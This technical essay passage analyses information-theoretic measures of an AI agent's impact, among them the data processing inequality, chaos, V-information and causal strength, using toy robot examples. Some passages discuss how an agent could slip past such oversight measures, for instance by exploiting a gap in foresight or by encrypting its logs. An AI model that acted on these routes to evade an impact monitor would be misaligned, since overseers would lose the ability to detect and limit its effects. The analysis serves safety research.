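The variables to read may be averages or totals that can't be determined from any single object. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an original, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. They repeat this with each new string, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 strings. If the original was equally likely to be 100 or 102 cm long, and each cut has a typical error of 1 cm, the length of a single final string has a typical error of about 3.2 cm and carries only 0.07 bits of information about the original length. The average length of all the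 final strings has a typical error of about 1 cm and carries 0.49 bits.

The inequality's first condition is that X must be a complete layer, one that every influence of A on Y has to cross. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting The Simpsons and the other the heart rates of the people inside. A distant receiver in the path of a beam picks up far more than a neighbour standing outside it. So finding no signal where the neighbour stands would not prove that none travels further.

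The inequality can also fail for a single action if the agent keeps acting afterwards. A robot that comes back every day to check on the parcel can restore a bit that would otherwise have been lost. In that case, A must stand for the whole series of actions, and the chain starts after the last one.

A version of the inequality also holds when the observer already knows a third variable, such as the starting state, provided the chain holds given that variable. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use this version in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* to bound how much an AI system can learn in one episode. Given what the system knew before, it cannot gain more information about its environment than its new data contain.

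### Optimization at a distance

Wentworth also uses distance to explain what makes something an agent. A rock counts as an optimizer if its goal can be to do whatever it does, but it barely changes the room it is in. A person planning a party arranges events far away in time and probably in space. Wentworth calls this optimization at a distance, and defines two things as far apart if many layers of causes lie between them.

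He measures optimization in bits. A marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. This cuts the possibilities in half twice, which is 2 bits of optimization. In general, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution with the optimizer at work (opt) from a reference distribution (ref). For successive layers M₁ and M₂, Wentworth proves that

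D(P(M₂|opt)‖P(M₂|ref)) ≤ D(P(M₁|opt)‖P(M₁|ref))

He assumes that the two cases differ only in the optimizer, so M₁ affects M₂ in the same way in both. The proof resembles the one for the data processing inequality. The joint divergence for the two layers equals the divergence for M₁ plus the average divergence for M₂ given M₁, and the second term is zero by this assumption. The joint divergence also equals the divergence for M₂ plus the average divergence for M₁ given M₂, and here the second term cannot be negative. The divergence for M₂ therefore cannot exceed the divergence for M₁.

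A reader pointed out that the result is already known and is related to the second law of thermodynamics, and that it fits our experience that rooms do not stay tidy. Wentworth had not realised that a textbook he owned already contained it.

Wentworth's quantity is a divergence between two distributions, not mutual information. If an agent always sends a 1 down the relay chain, its action has zero mutual information with any later state, because the action never varies. Compared with a reference that sends 0 and 1 equally often, the same agent applies 1 bit of optimization to its own output, 0.531 bits after one relay and 0.320 bits after two. Mutual information is an average of such divergences, and Wentworth's theorem applies to each of them, so the data processing inequality follows from the theorem. By the same reasoning, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the on and off futures cannot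 grow with distance either.

How much the theorem rules out depends on the reference. One reader considered an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. In an hour the player makes 36 million inputs, so anything the player can make certain must have had a probability of at least 1 in 2 to the power of 36 million under random key presses. Another reader replied that a game receives no random key presses when its player walks away. If the reference is an untouched keyboard, a single key press has infinite divergence from it, and the theorem rules out nothing. Wentworth agreed that his work did not settle where the reference should come from.

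Another commenter imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence that reshapes the world. This counts as little optimization, because the chance of typing those few lines at random is not extremely small. Wentworth accepted this, but replied that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims at. Without those bits, the sender cannot steer the world to a specific outcome that was not already likely.

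He is right about steering. Picking one goal out of a million, for example, takes about 20 additional bits. But an overseer concerned about side effects would object to the reshaping whatever its goal, and one bit can have enormous consequences. The reply therefore does not show that the number of bits measures the size of a change.

Distance does help distinguish sending the code from trivial acts. Suppose two people each toss a coin, one to decide whether to send the code and the other to decide whether to hum a tune. Each choice initially has 1 bit of mutual information with the world. A century later, whether the first person sent the code could be inferred from almost anything on Earth, while probably no trace would remain of whether the second person hummed.

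### When to read

Reading the world variables late excludes trivial effects, but it can exclude serious ones too. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. They argue that if nobody today can tell whether this person existed, the person's impact was low by definition. By that standard, someone who murdered this Londoner may have had a low impact too, although a reading taken the day after the murder would have shown the harm.

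Delayed effects cause the opposite problem. Suppose the delivery robot has a 50% chance of denting a water pipe whenever it takes the short path. A dented pipe leaks slowly and brings down the ceiling below it after 30 days. The owners then replace the pipe and the ceiling and file the plumber's invoice. If the robot takes each path half the time, the information about its path in each place is as follows.

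| Variable | Day 1 (bits) | Day 31 (bits) | Day 365 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent in the pipe | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Plumber's invoice | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
| All three together | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |

The bottom row never rises, in line with the data processing inequality. The information about the ceiling can rise from zero because the ceiling alone is not a complete layer, and on day 1 the information is in the pipe. A designer who reads only ceilings and stops after a week measures zero. Reading pipes as well would give the full amount on the first day, but equal protection against other delayed harms would require reading many other nearby things.

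Reading the world at several times is therefore safer than picking one horizon. The designer should not add up the information from each reading, because the pipe and the ceiling on day 31 reveal the same fact and the sum would count it twice. The designer can instead use the largest single value, or compute the mutual information between the agent's actions and all the readings taken together.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the futures with the AI on and off in a slice of the world about 50 years ahead. This leaves time for slow effects to develop, but by then nobody may be able to detect the ceiling's collapse. Takahashi and Hayashi want to compare how efficiently AI systems turn energy into control of their surroundings. They ask researchers to report the horizon, the interval between readings and any resets, because without these details two figures in bits may describe different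 things.

### Chaos and foreseeable effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat could cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, the tornado does not happen. The delivery robot also stirs the air, so its choice of path may change all later weather, but nobody can predict how.

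Wentworth uses billiard balls to explain the mechanism on AXRP. Uncertainty about where the balls are going roughly doubles with each collision. At that rate, a difference of one nanometre grows to 6.7 cm, more than the width of a ball, in 26 collisions. On an ideal table without friction, the total energy stays the same, so an observer could still tell much later whether the shot was hard or soft, but not whether it was aimed slightly to the left or to the right.

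A toy model adapted from another of his examples shows what this does to mutual information. The agent sets one bit, and nature sets 99 others at random. A storm follows if the total number of ones is odd, so flipping the agent's bit always changes whether there is a storm. But an observer who does not know nature's bits assigns the storm a 50% probability whichever bit the agent chose. The action and the storm therefore share no information unless the observer learns whether nature's bits contain an odd or even number of ones.

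An observer with guesses about nature's bits can recover some of the information, as long as the guesses are very good.

| How often the observer is right about each of nature's bits | Information between action and storm (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.013 |
| 99.9% | 0.564 |
| 99.99% | 0.920 |
| 100% | 1 |

The real atmosphere has far more unknowns. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of weather prediction at about 10 days, after which forecasters can give only statistics. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, because any initial uncertainty grows over time. A realistic predictor would therefore find almost no mutual information between the robot's path and next month's weather.

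Armstrong and Levinstein count this as a merit, and it is why they do not blame the AI for an election whose result depended on what a capricious voter ate for breakfast. They add that an AI which cannot predict an outcome precisely will probably give it similar probabilities whether the AI is on or off, which helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. Yudkowsky instead worries that only foreseen harm would then count, and both views can be tested on cases.

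Suppose first that the AI manipulates the voter deliberately. It wants Alice to win and can work out which breakfast will persuade the voter to choose her. Alice has an even chance of winning with the AI off and is certain to win with it on. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two futures is then 0.311 bits, whereas it is zero if the AI picks the breakfast blindly. The on/off comparison therefore distinguishes the two cases, as Armstrong and Levinstein hoped. The on-policy information between the breakfast and the winner does not, because Alice wins whichever breakfast the AI serves.

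Yudkowsky also fears that chaos could make an agent reckless. If every act stirs the whole atmosphere, a penalty that counts changes is already at its maximum, and directing a hurricane at a city would not increase it. A penalty on information would still increase, because the path of a hurricane the agent can aim would depend on the agent's choice and so carry information about it. Aiming the hurricane would also take sustained effort, since AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day as new uncertainties grew. Another danger Yudkowsky lists is that an agent might calm the weather to limit its own future effects. An agent penalised on information would gain nothing by doing this, because calmer weather would make the effects of its actions easier to predict and so raise the penalty.

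The harder case is harm that the agent causes but could not have foreseen. Chaos is a good excuse when the best possible forecast gives a hurricane the same probability after either of two actions, because neither action is then the more dangerous choice and penalising one would protect nobody. The excuse holds only if the mutual information between action and outcome is zero or extremely small. With two equally likely actions, even 0.001 bits allows one of them to carry a 1 in 500 risk of a disaster that the other would never cause.

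Ignorance is a much weaker reason than chaos for leaving an effect out of the measure. If the robot cleans up spills with an untested new solvent that causes cancer, a forecast based on current knowledge will show no information between the use of the solvent and later illness. But the harm isn't chaotic, and a large enough trial would reveal it. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against a measure that counts only the effects the agent's current model predicts, but it has much less force against one that counts the effects anyone could predict with good evidence. Designers can only approximate the second measure, by using the best model available and recalculating as records of actual outcomes come in.

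### Resolution

Chaos makes information unavailable to observers but doesn't destroy it. In AXRP, Filan asks how anyone can be uncertain in a deterministic universe where different initial states always lead to different later states. Wentworth answers that information is lost between the state of the world and what a person can observe of it. A ruler has limited precision, so many different arrangements of a set of balls look the same. A person also couldn't know the exact state of everything else, because the atoms in one body cannot store the states of all the atoms outside it.

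An observer without such limits would find that a reversible deterministic world preserves all information about the agent's choices forever. The data processing inequality still holds, but the mutual information does not decrease with distance, so distance would not help separate trivial acts from important ones.

Exact reading also makes the measure far too large. Suppose the robot can stand the vase anywhere along a one-metre shelf. If an observer reads the vase's position to the nearest centimetre, the robot has 100 distinguishable options, or 6.64 bits. Reading to the nearest millimetre gives 9.97 bits and to the nearest nanometre 29.9 bits, and the figure grows without limit as the reading gets finer. At the nanometre scale, the vase's position counts for about thirty times as much as whether it is broken, which adds at most 1 bit.

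Takahashi and Hayashi deal with this by defining ε-empowerment. Before computing the channel capacity, they divide the observations into cells of a fixed size ε or assume a fixed amount of sensor noise. They also require the same resolution for every system in a comparison. Limiting the resolution makes the capacity finite, but somebody still has to choose ε. A sensible choice for the vase would distinguish a broken one from an intact one and ignore shifts of a millimetre.

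Coarse readings can also make information seem to increase over time. If a player moves a billiard ball by one nanometre and someone reads the table to the nearest millimetre, the reading shows no change at first. After about 20 collisions, the difference has grown to a millimetre, and an observer who knew everything else exactly could detect it. The exact state of the table contained the information from the start. A coarse reading is not a complete layer, so low information in it now does not guarantee low information later.

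### Whose predictions count

Even an exact record is of no use to an observer who cannot decode it. Suppose an agent logs its actions as a million random bits and encrypts the log with a secret 256-bit key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so an observer with unlimited computing power could narrow the log down to at most that many candidates. The encrypted file therefore has at least 999,744 bits of mutual information with the log. But if the encryption is sound, an observer with realistic computing power and no key could not predict any entry better than by guessing.

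Usable information, or V-information, takes these limits into account. V is the set of predictors that the observer is able to run. The usable information that a trace Y holds about the action A is

I_V(Y→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Y)

where H_V(A|Y) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f(A|Y) that any predictor f in V achieves, and H_V(A) is the same for predictors that do not see Y. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only programs that a laptop can run in a day, the encrypted file holds practically none.

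The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information. If someone with the key decrypts the log and prints it, the printout holds a million usable bits for a reader who could not have decrypted the log even with the key. An overseer who measures usable information therefore cannot assume that a low reading close to the agent rules out a high one further away.

Takahashi and Hayashi use a related idea to measure what a system has learned when they cannot compute mutual information. They look for the shortest description of the data that a model can give using a fixed amount of computation. They count the length of the model as structure and the length of whatever it leaves unexplained as noise. With more computation, some of that noise may turn out to be structure.

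Armstrong and Levinstein face the same choice. They would like the future to look identical with the AI on or off, even to an unlimited reasoner who can examine the entire state of the world 50 years ahead. The AI is limited, so it can only estimate what that reasoner would conclude. They also admit that such a reasoner might always find some trace of the AI, however careful the AI had been, so they turn to the measure based on sample size described earlier.

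A weaker observer avoids this problem but may miss effects that the agent foresees. The agent could then cause a disaster through steps whose outcome it can calculate and the observer cannot, and the measured information would stay low until the disaster was obvious. The set V should therefore include predictors at least as good as the agent's own.

A gap in foresight between an agent and its overseer is more dangerous in domains where good predictions are possible but difficult. AI Impacts contrasts chess, where the best computers have outplayed the best people since 1997, with pinball, where nobody can plan a shot beyond a few bounces. Greater intelligence adds little foresight in a strongly chaotic system. But a skilled pinball player could still aim for the less chaotic parts of the board, and an agent with a long-range plan would have a similar reason to work through the most predictable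 parts of the world.

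## Separating what the agent causes from what merely goes with its actions

In most of the examples so far, the robot's choices varied independently of everything else in the house, so any information they shared with a later state came from the robot's influence on that state. Real agents respond to their circumstances, which can also affect the rest of the world. Mutual information can then be high even if the agent has no influence, and it can be zero even if the agent determines the outcome.

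### An order sheet and a heater

Every morning, head office sends the same order sheet to a delivery robot and to a clerk in another city. The sheet O lists a red parcel or a blue one with equal probability. The robot delivers the listed parcel (A), and an hour later the clerk sends out the invoice for it (C). Anyone who knows which parcel the robot delivered can tell what the invoice will be:

I(A;C) = H(C) − H(C|A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

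But if someone reprogrammed the robot to deliver the blue parcel every day, the clerk would send the same invoices as before. The sheet is a common cause of the delivery and the invoice, and the robot has no influence on the clerk. A penalty on I(A;C) would still penalize the robot for the clerk's work, and the robot could avoid the penalty by ignoring its orders and picking parcels at random. The sheet determines the invoice, so an observer who has read the sheet learns nothing more about the invoice from the delivery, and I(A;C|O) is zero.

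The robot also looks after a greenhouse heater. A faulty timer switches the heater off on half of all nights, at random (D = 1). A button on the heater turns it on if it is off, and off if it is on. The robot presses the button (A = 1) exactly when it finds the heater off, so A always equals D. Let Y be 1 if the heater is off after the robot's visit. Then

Y = A xor D

where xor gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

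| D, timer switched heater off | A, robot pressed button | Y, heater off afterwards | Frequency with the actual robot | Frequency with random presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The actual robot controls the outcome so completely that Y is always 0. A constant has no entropy, so I(A;Y) and I(A;Y|D) are both zero. Yet without the robot the plants would go cold on half of all nights, and the robot could leave them cold on any night by pressing at the wrong time.

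Making the robot press at random is not enough to reveal its influence. The heater then ends up off half the time after a press and half the time after no press, so I(A;Y) is still zero. An observer who also knows what the timer did can predict the outcome from the robot's action:

I(A;Y|D) = H(Y|D) − H(Y|A,D) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

So the action must vary independently of the disturbance, and the observer must know the disturbance.

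### Setting the action from outside

Researchers often describe causes with a directed graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The order sheet has an arrow to the delivery and another to the invoice. Each variable depends on its direct causes, so the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(o,a,c) = P(o) P(a|o) P(c|o)

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. Computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(A = a). To compute its effects, delete the factor that normally determines A and leave the other factors as they were:

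P(o,c|do(a)) = P(o) P(c|o)

An observer who sees the robot deliver a blue parcel can be certain that the invoice will be for a blue parcel. If the observer instead sets the robot's action a, the probability of an invoice for a blue parcel stays at one half, whatever a is.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use this operation to build a measure in bits. They compare it to tracing a river's water by adding a dye that the river does not normally contain. Injecting noise unrelated to anything else in a system would work similarly, since any part that later shares information with the noise must lie downstream. But quantities of information do not add up as quantities of water do, so Ay and Polani compute the flow in the undisturbed system from its causal graph.

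Their information flow from A to Y is

I(A→Y) = Σ p(a) D(P(Y|do(a)) ‖ P*(Y))

where P*(Y) is the average of P(Y|do(a)) over the actions, weighted by p(a). This is the average-of-divergences formula for mutual information with do(a) in place of observing a. It is interventional information, mutual information computed with the actions set from outside, and here each action keeps its on-policy probability. From the delivery to the invoice it is zero, as it should be.

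The on/off comparison can also mistake correlation for causation. If the owners switch the robot off only on holidays, when the clerk is also away, comparing on days with off days will make the clerk's invoices look like an effect of the robot. Armstrong and Levinstein's imaginary unstable gas avoids this problem because it blocks the start signal at random, so the blocked cases do not otherwise differ from the rest.

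An agent's own plan can be a common cause too. Suppose the delivery robot turns on a green lamp before heading for the kitchen and a red one before heading for the study. The lamp's color shares 1 bit of information with the parcel's later position, but changing the lamp by hand would not change where the parcel ends up. Song and colleagues' estimates for language-model agents may include some information of this kind, because the agent's hidden goal could affect both its next action and the actions after it. Intervening on the whole sequence of actions avoids this problem if we want to measure the agent's total influence.

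For the heater, the information flow from the robot's action to the outcome is zero. If someone sets A to either value regardless of D, the heater ends up off half the time. Ay and Polani also define the flow when another variable is imposed, meaning that someone sets it from outside:

I(A→Y|do(D)) = Σ p(d) Σ p(a|do(d)) D(P(Y|do(a,d)) ‖ P*(Y|do(d)))

This again averages over a, using the action probabilities that result from setting D. But the robot copies D, so setting D to any value leaves only one possible action, and this flow is zero as well.

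Imposing the robot's action instead shows its role. In normal operation, the flow from the timer to the outcome is zero, because the robot cancels everything the timer does. Holding the robot's action at a fixed value raises that flow to 1 bit, which is the variation the robot normally suppresses. Ay and Polani use an example with the same structure to show that imposing a variable can increase a flow as well as reduce it.

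### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, measure the strength of an arrow in a causal graph by what would change if it were cut. They treat the arrow as a wire that carries the value of a cause to its effect. When they cut the wire, they feed the effect a substitute variable that has the same distribution as the cause but is independent of everything else. The causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original joint distribution from the distribution after the cut.

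They illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from the decision to be vaccinated to infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. The causal strength measures how much this breaks the link between people's decisions and whether they get infected.

For the heater, cut the wire from the button and feed it with presses copied from randomly chosen other days. The heater still receives a press on half of all mornings, but the presses no longer match the timer's faults. The new distribution of the outcome is

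P_cut(y|d) = Σ p(a′) P(y|a′,d)

and the strength of the arrow from A to Y is

C(A→Y) = Σ p(a,d) D(P(Y|a,d) ‖ P_cut(Y|d))

The heater is certain to be on before the cut and is on half the time after it. The divergence is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, for both values of D, so the strength is 1 bit. In the order-sheet case, no arrow leads from the delivery to the invoice, so there is nothing to cut and the strength is zero.

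Janzing and colleagues prove that their measure satisfies five conditions that they consider natural for causal strength, though they do not claim that the list is complete:

- Removing arrows whose combined strength is zero must leave a graph that is still compatible with the data.
- If one variable affects another and the graph contains nothing else, the strength must equal their mutual information.
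- The strength must depend only on how the effect responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- It must be at least as large as the information that cause and effect share given the effect's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so must every arrow in it.

Plain mutual information fails because a common cause D can make it positive even when the action A has no effect on the future state Y, as in the order-sheet case. Conditioning on D can hide a real influence. If A is a perfect copy of D, an observer who knows D learns nothing new from A, so I(A;Y|D) is zero however strongly A affects Y.

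In the heater example, this failure grows as the robot improves. If the robot makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the heater is on or off, the outcome is also wrong with probability e.

| Robot's error rate | I(A;Y) (bits) | I(A;Y\|D), also the flow imposing D (bits) | Causal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.081 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

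Penalising the third column would favour a reliable robot over a careless one, even though the heater depends on the button equally in every row. Janzing and colleagues object to information flow partly because the imposed flow tends to zero as the copying becomes perfect. They also object that information flow can change with the causal relation between A and D, even if the joint distribution and the heater's response to A and D stay the same.

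They prove a formula that accounts for the missing bits:

C(A→Y) = I(A;Y|D) + D(P(Y|D) ‖ P_cut(Y|D))

When the error rate is 10 per cent, the first term is 0.469 bits and the second is 0.531 bits. The first term comes from the robot's mistakes, which make its actions unpredictable even to someone who knows D. The second compares the regulated outcome with the outcome after the cut, and it contains all of a perfect regulator's influence.

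The second term is zero when A and D are independent, so randomising the action while recording the disturbance gives the same answer as cutting the arrow. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this kind of measure to learning agents. It measures the information that an action shares with an object's next state, given the current state, and shows that this is the causal strength at a single state if the policy does not depend on the state. The actual heater robot's policy does depend on the state, and the same formula gives zero for it.

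Causal strength has drawbacks as a measure of impact. Like on-policy information, it is zero for any agent that always does the same thing. Causal strength is zero here because an independent copy of a constant is the same constant.

The measure is also defined for individual arrows or sets of arrows, and an agent usually affects the world through many. Suppose a robot leaves three identical notes and the clerk follows the majority. Cutting the arrow from any one note to the clerk changes nothing, so each arrow has zero strength, but cutting all three together gives a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use a similar example to show why an analyst must sometimes cut arrows together.

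Cutting the arrows together can also count the same fact repeatedly. If a robot tosses a fair coin and tells the result to a hundred people, the hundred arrows have a combined strength of 100 bits, although the robot's message shares only 1 bit with everything those people heard. The combined strength doesn't reliably measure how many people are affected, because a hundred copies of a trivial log entry would score the same. To count the fact once, an overseer can replace the action at its source with a single independent copy and let all the arrows carry it. The strength of the agent's outgoing arrows depends on their immediate effects, so to measure distant effects, the overseer can then compare only the distant variables before and after the replacement.

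Causal strength also does not assign responsibility. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the strength of an arrow does not depend on how its starting variable got its value. The arrow from the robot's choice to the parcel's position has a strength of 1 bit whether the robot picked the room itself or followed an order. This is acceptable for an impact measure, since a harmful act is just as harmful when ordered, but an overseer who wants to know where the decision came from needs another measure.

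### Agents that respond to what they see

Most agents act repeatedly, and each action depends on the effects of earlier ones. A single action variable and a single outcome variable cannot represent this, so researchers use sequences of actions A₁, …, Aₙ and states S₁, …, Sₙ, where each action Aᵢ comes just before state Sᵢ.

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is the information that past actions add to a prediction of the next state when the past states are already known:

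TE = I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, adds up such terms over time:

I(Aⁿ→Sⁿ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

where Aⁿ and Sⁿ stand for the whole sequences. Conditioning on past states prevents double counting. If the robot switches on a lamp on Monday and the lamp stays on all week, the sum counts the switch once, because Monday's lamp already predicts Tuesday's.

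The same conditioning can hide an influence. Ay and Polani describe two processes that copy each other's state at every step, starting with one at 0 and the other at 1. Each process alternates between 0 and 1, so its own past predicts its next state perfectly, and the transfer entropy between them is zero even though each gets its next state entirely from the other. If each process instead switched its own state at every step, regardless of the other's state, an observer would see the same sequences and again compute a transfer entropy of zero. The information flow, with the receiving process's past imposed, is 1 bit when the processes copy each other and 0 when they do not.

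Janzing and colleagues admit that this comparison is rather unfair, since no amount of observation could distinguish the two systems. They therefore give each copy a probability ε of being wrong, which makes the interaction detectable in principle. Their formulas give the following values.

| Probability that a copy is wrong | Transfer entropy (bits) | Causal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.531 |
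| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.919 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.989 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the copying improves, causal strength rises towards 1 bit and transfer entropy falls towards zero. According to the same paper, directed information has the same defect, because it also conditions on the receiving sequence's entire past.

Even so, directed information separates two things that plain mutual information mixes together. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use it to compare an agent's influence on its observations with its response to them. They start from a conservation law that James Massey and a co-author published in 2005. With O₁, …, Oₙ for the observations, it is

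I(Aⁿ;Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ→Oⁿ) + Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

The first term on the right is outward influence, from actions to observations. The sum after it is the response, from earlier observations to later actions. The law follows from applying the chain rule twice at each step. Adding a new action increases the total information by the information that action shares with earlier observations, given the earlier actions. Adding the next observation increases the total by the information that observation shares with the actions so far, given the earlier observations. These increases are the terms of the two sums.

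Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to switch on a lamp in another room. It then checks for rain, which has a 50% chance, and puts on a rain cover if it is raining. Finally, it looks at the lamp. Its two actions share 2 bits of information with its two observations. One bit is outward influence, because the robot controlled the lamp. The other is response, because the rain determined whether the robot put on its cover. A penalty on both bits would penalize the robot for responding to the rain as well as for controlling the lamp, while a penalty on directed information would count only the lamp.

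Abel and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the directed information from its actions to its observations, and its plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. Their empowerment describes one particular agent, which can respond to observations as it acts, whereas Klyubin and colleagues take a maximum over ways of choosing fixed sequences of actions. Since the agent's outputs are the environment's inputs and vice versa, the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed a limit set by the available actions and observations and the length of time considered.

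An extension of directed information covers chosen periods, so it can measure, for example, how much the morning's actions affected the afternoon's observations. It conditions on everything recorded before the period starts, because an early action might determine both a later action and a later observation. This removes the effect of recorded common causes, but the order sheet in the earlier example is not in the record. The directed information from deliveries to invoices is therefore 1 bit per day, although the robot never influences an invoice. Adding the order sheets to the known history reduces the directed information to zero.

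Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, turns the conservation law into a budget. If all dependence between an agent's actions and observations passes through an interface, and the record B of what crosses it has an entropy of at most b bits, then

outward influence + response = I(Aⁿ;Oⁿ) ≤ b

The equality is the conservation law, and the limit follows from the data processing inequality. A robot whose link to the world carries at most 20 bits per episode can have 15 bits of influence and 5 of response, or the reverse, but not 15 of each. Csaky concludes that easy control may use up a narrow interface's capacity and leave little for gathering evidence.

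The budget could help an overseer limit an agent's influence without knowing what the agent will do. But it holds only if nothing bypasses the interface. If the actions and observations both depend on an order sheet that never crosses the link, they can share one bit of mutual information even though the link carries nothing. The budget also limits only the number of bits, so it doesn't limit how large their consequences are.

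Directed information does not solve the heater case. Suppose the timer and the robot repeat their routine every day, and the observations include both the timer's faults and the final state of the heater. The heater is on every morning after the robot's visit, so knowing the robot's action doesn't improve a forecast of the heater's state. The robot does not affect the timer either, so its outward directed information is zero. The timer's faults determine the robot's actions and so contribute 1 bit of response per day. Under the conservation law, the whole exchange therefore counts as response, even though this response keeps the greenhouse warm.

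Only a different policy would show the influence. A robot that pressed the button at random would have 1 bit of outward directed information per day and no response. Csaky describes a related effect in which an agent can predict a variable perfectly by overwriting it, without learning anything about the hidden state of the world. For example, a language agent can make a user's answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow set of choices.

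### Which causal measure to use

The table shows the measures for both cases. Transfer entropy and directed information are given per day, and the recorded history excludes the order sheet.

| Measure | Delivery and invoice (bits) | Button and heater (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional mutual information, given O or D | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, imposing O or D | 0 | 0 |
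| Transfer entropy | 1 | 0 |
| Directed information | 1 | 0 |
| Causal strength | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional information with random actions, given O or D | 0 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between switching the robot on and off | 0 | 0.311 |

The last row assumes that the robot never presses the button when the robot is off. The heater is then off on half of the mornings when the robot is off, and never off when the robot is on. These are the same probabilities as for the vase when the robot always took the short path. An observer who also knows what the timer did gets more information about whether the robot was on. On nights when the timer works properly, the robot makes no difference, so the observer learns nothing from the heater. On the other nights, the final state of the heater reveals whether the robot was on. The observer gets 0.5 bits on average.

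Only the measures in the last three rows are right in both cases. To measure what an agent could do, a designer should use interventional information, with the relevant circumstances known and the action probabilities chosen to maximise it. This is empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense, computed from a causal model. To measure what the agent actually does, the on/off comparison is better, provided it is computed from interventions. Unlike causal strength, it detects an agent that does the same harmful thing every time. Causal strength is still useful for measuring how much an outcome depends on the agent matching its actions to circumstances.

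Directed information can be applied to records of agents whose behaviour varies, if the records include the likely common causes. A perfect regulator produces the same low value as an idle one, so a low value does not prove that an agent has little influence.

The first difficulty with a causal measure is that it requires a causal model. Janzing and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two or more of the observed ones. They also assume that the model specifies what would happen under combinations of causes that never occur, which they note nobody can learn from observation alone, even with the correct graph. The greenhouse records, for example, contain no morning when the robot pressed the button while the heater was on. To find out what would happen then, someone has to inspect the wiring, build a reliable simulation or occasionally override the robot, though overriding it may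 leave the plants cold.

Ay and Polani give an example in which information flow depends on behaviour that never appears in the data. A fair coin sets X and Y to the same value, and without intervention a third variable Z always equals both. In one system, Z always copies X. In another, Z copies X when X and Y agree and is random when they differ. X and Y never differ unless someone intervenes, so both systems produce identical data. When an intervention sets Y, the information flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bits in the second.

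The designer must also decide what to hold fixed. Fixing something that the agent affects can erase part of its impact. If a robot leaves a gate open and a dog gets out and tramples a flower bed, the robot appears harmless once the dog's position is held fixed. Ay and Polani's example of a split channel shows the same loss in bits. A source sends one bit directly to a receiver and another through an intermediate variable. If both bits are fair and independent, the total flow is 2 bits, but imposing the intermediate variable reduces it to 1. An impact measure should therefore let people, animals and machines react to the agent as they normally would. A measure of the agent's total effect should treat only circumstances that existed before it acted as known. (Effects along particular paths need separate treatment, because the task itself requires some of them.)

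We must also choose how many of those earlier circumstances to include. Leaving out the timer hides the robot's control of the heater. Including the position of every air molecule would go too far, since any movement of the robot's arm could then count as a cause of next month's storms. A reasonable compromise is to include whatever the agent can observe and anything else a well-equipped forecaster could know when the agent acts. This would include the timer, because the robot can see whether the heater is off before it decides to press the button.

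## Estimating the number of bits

The figures in the earlier examples came from assumed probabilities, such as the vase's even chance of breaking on the short path. An analyst studying a real agent has to find these probabilities or use a method that doesn't need them. The choice depends on how much the analyst knows about the environment, which may be a complete table of probabilities or only records of what the agent did and what happened next.

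The direction of the error also matters. Researchers who want agents to have more influence can train them on an underestimate, because the true influence is then at least as large as the estimate. A penalty or safety limit needs an overestimate, because an underestimate can leave out some of the influence it is meant to restrict. Most common sample-based estimators, however, are designed to give underestimates.

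### A small model with known probabilities

If the analyst can list every action, every outcome and the probability of each outcome after each action, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the channel capacity. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut introduced it in the 1970s. It starts from action probabilities p(a) that leave no action out, then repeats two steps:

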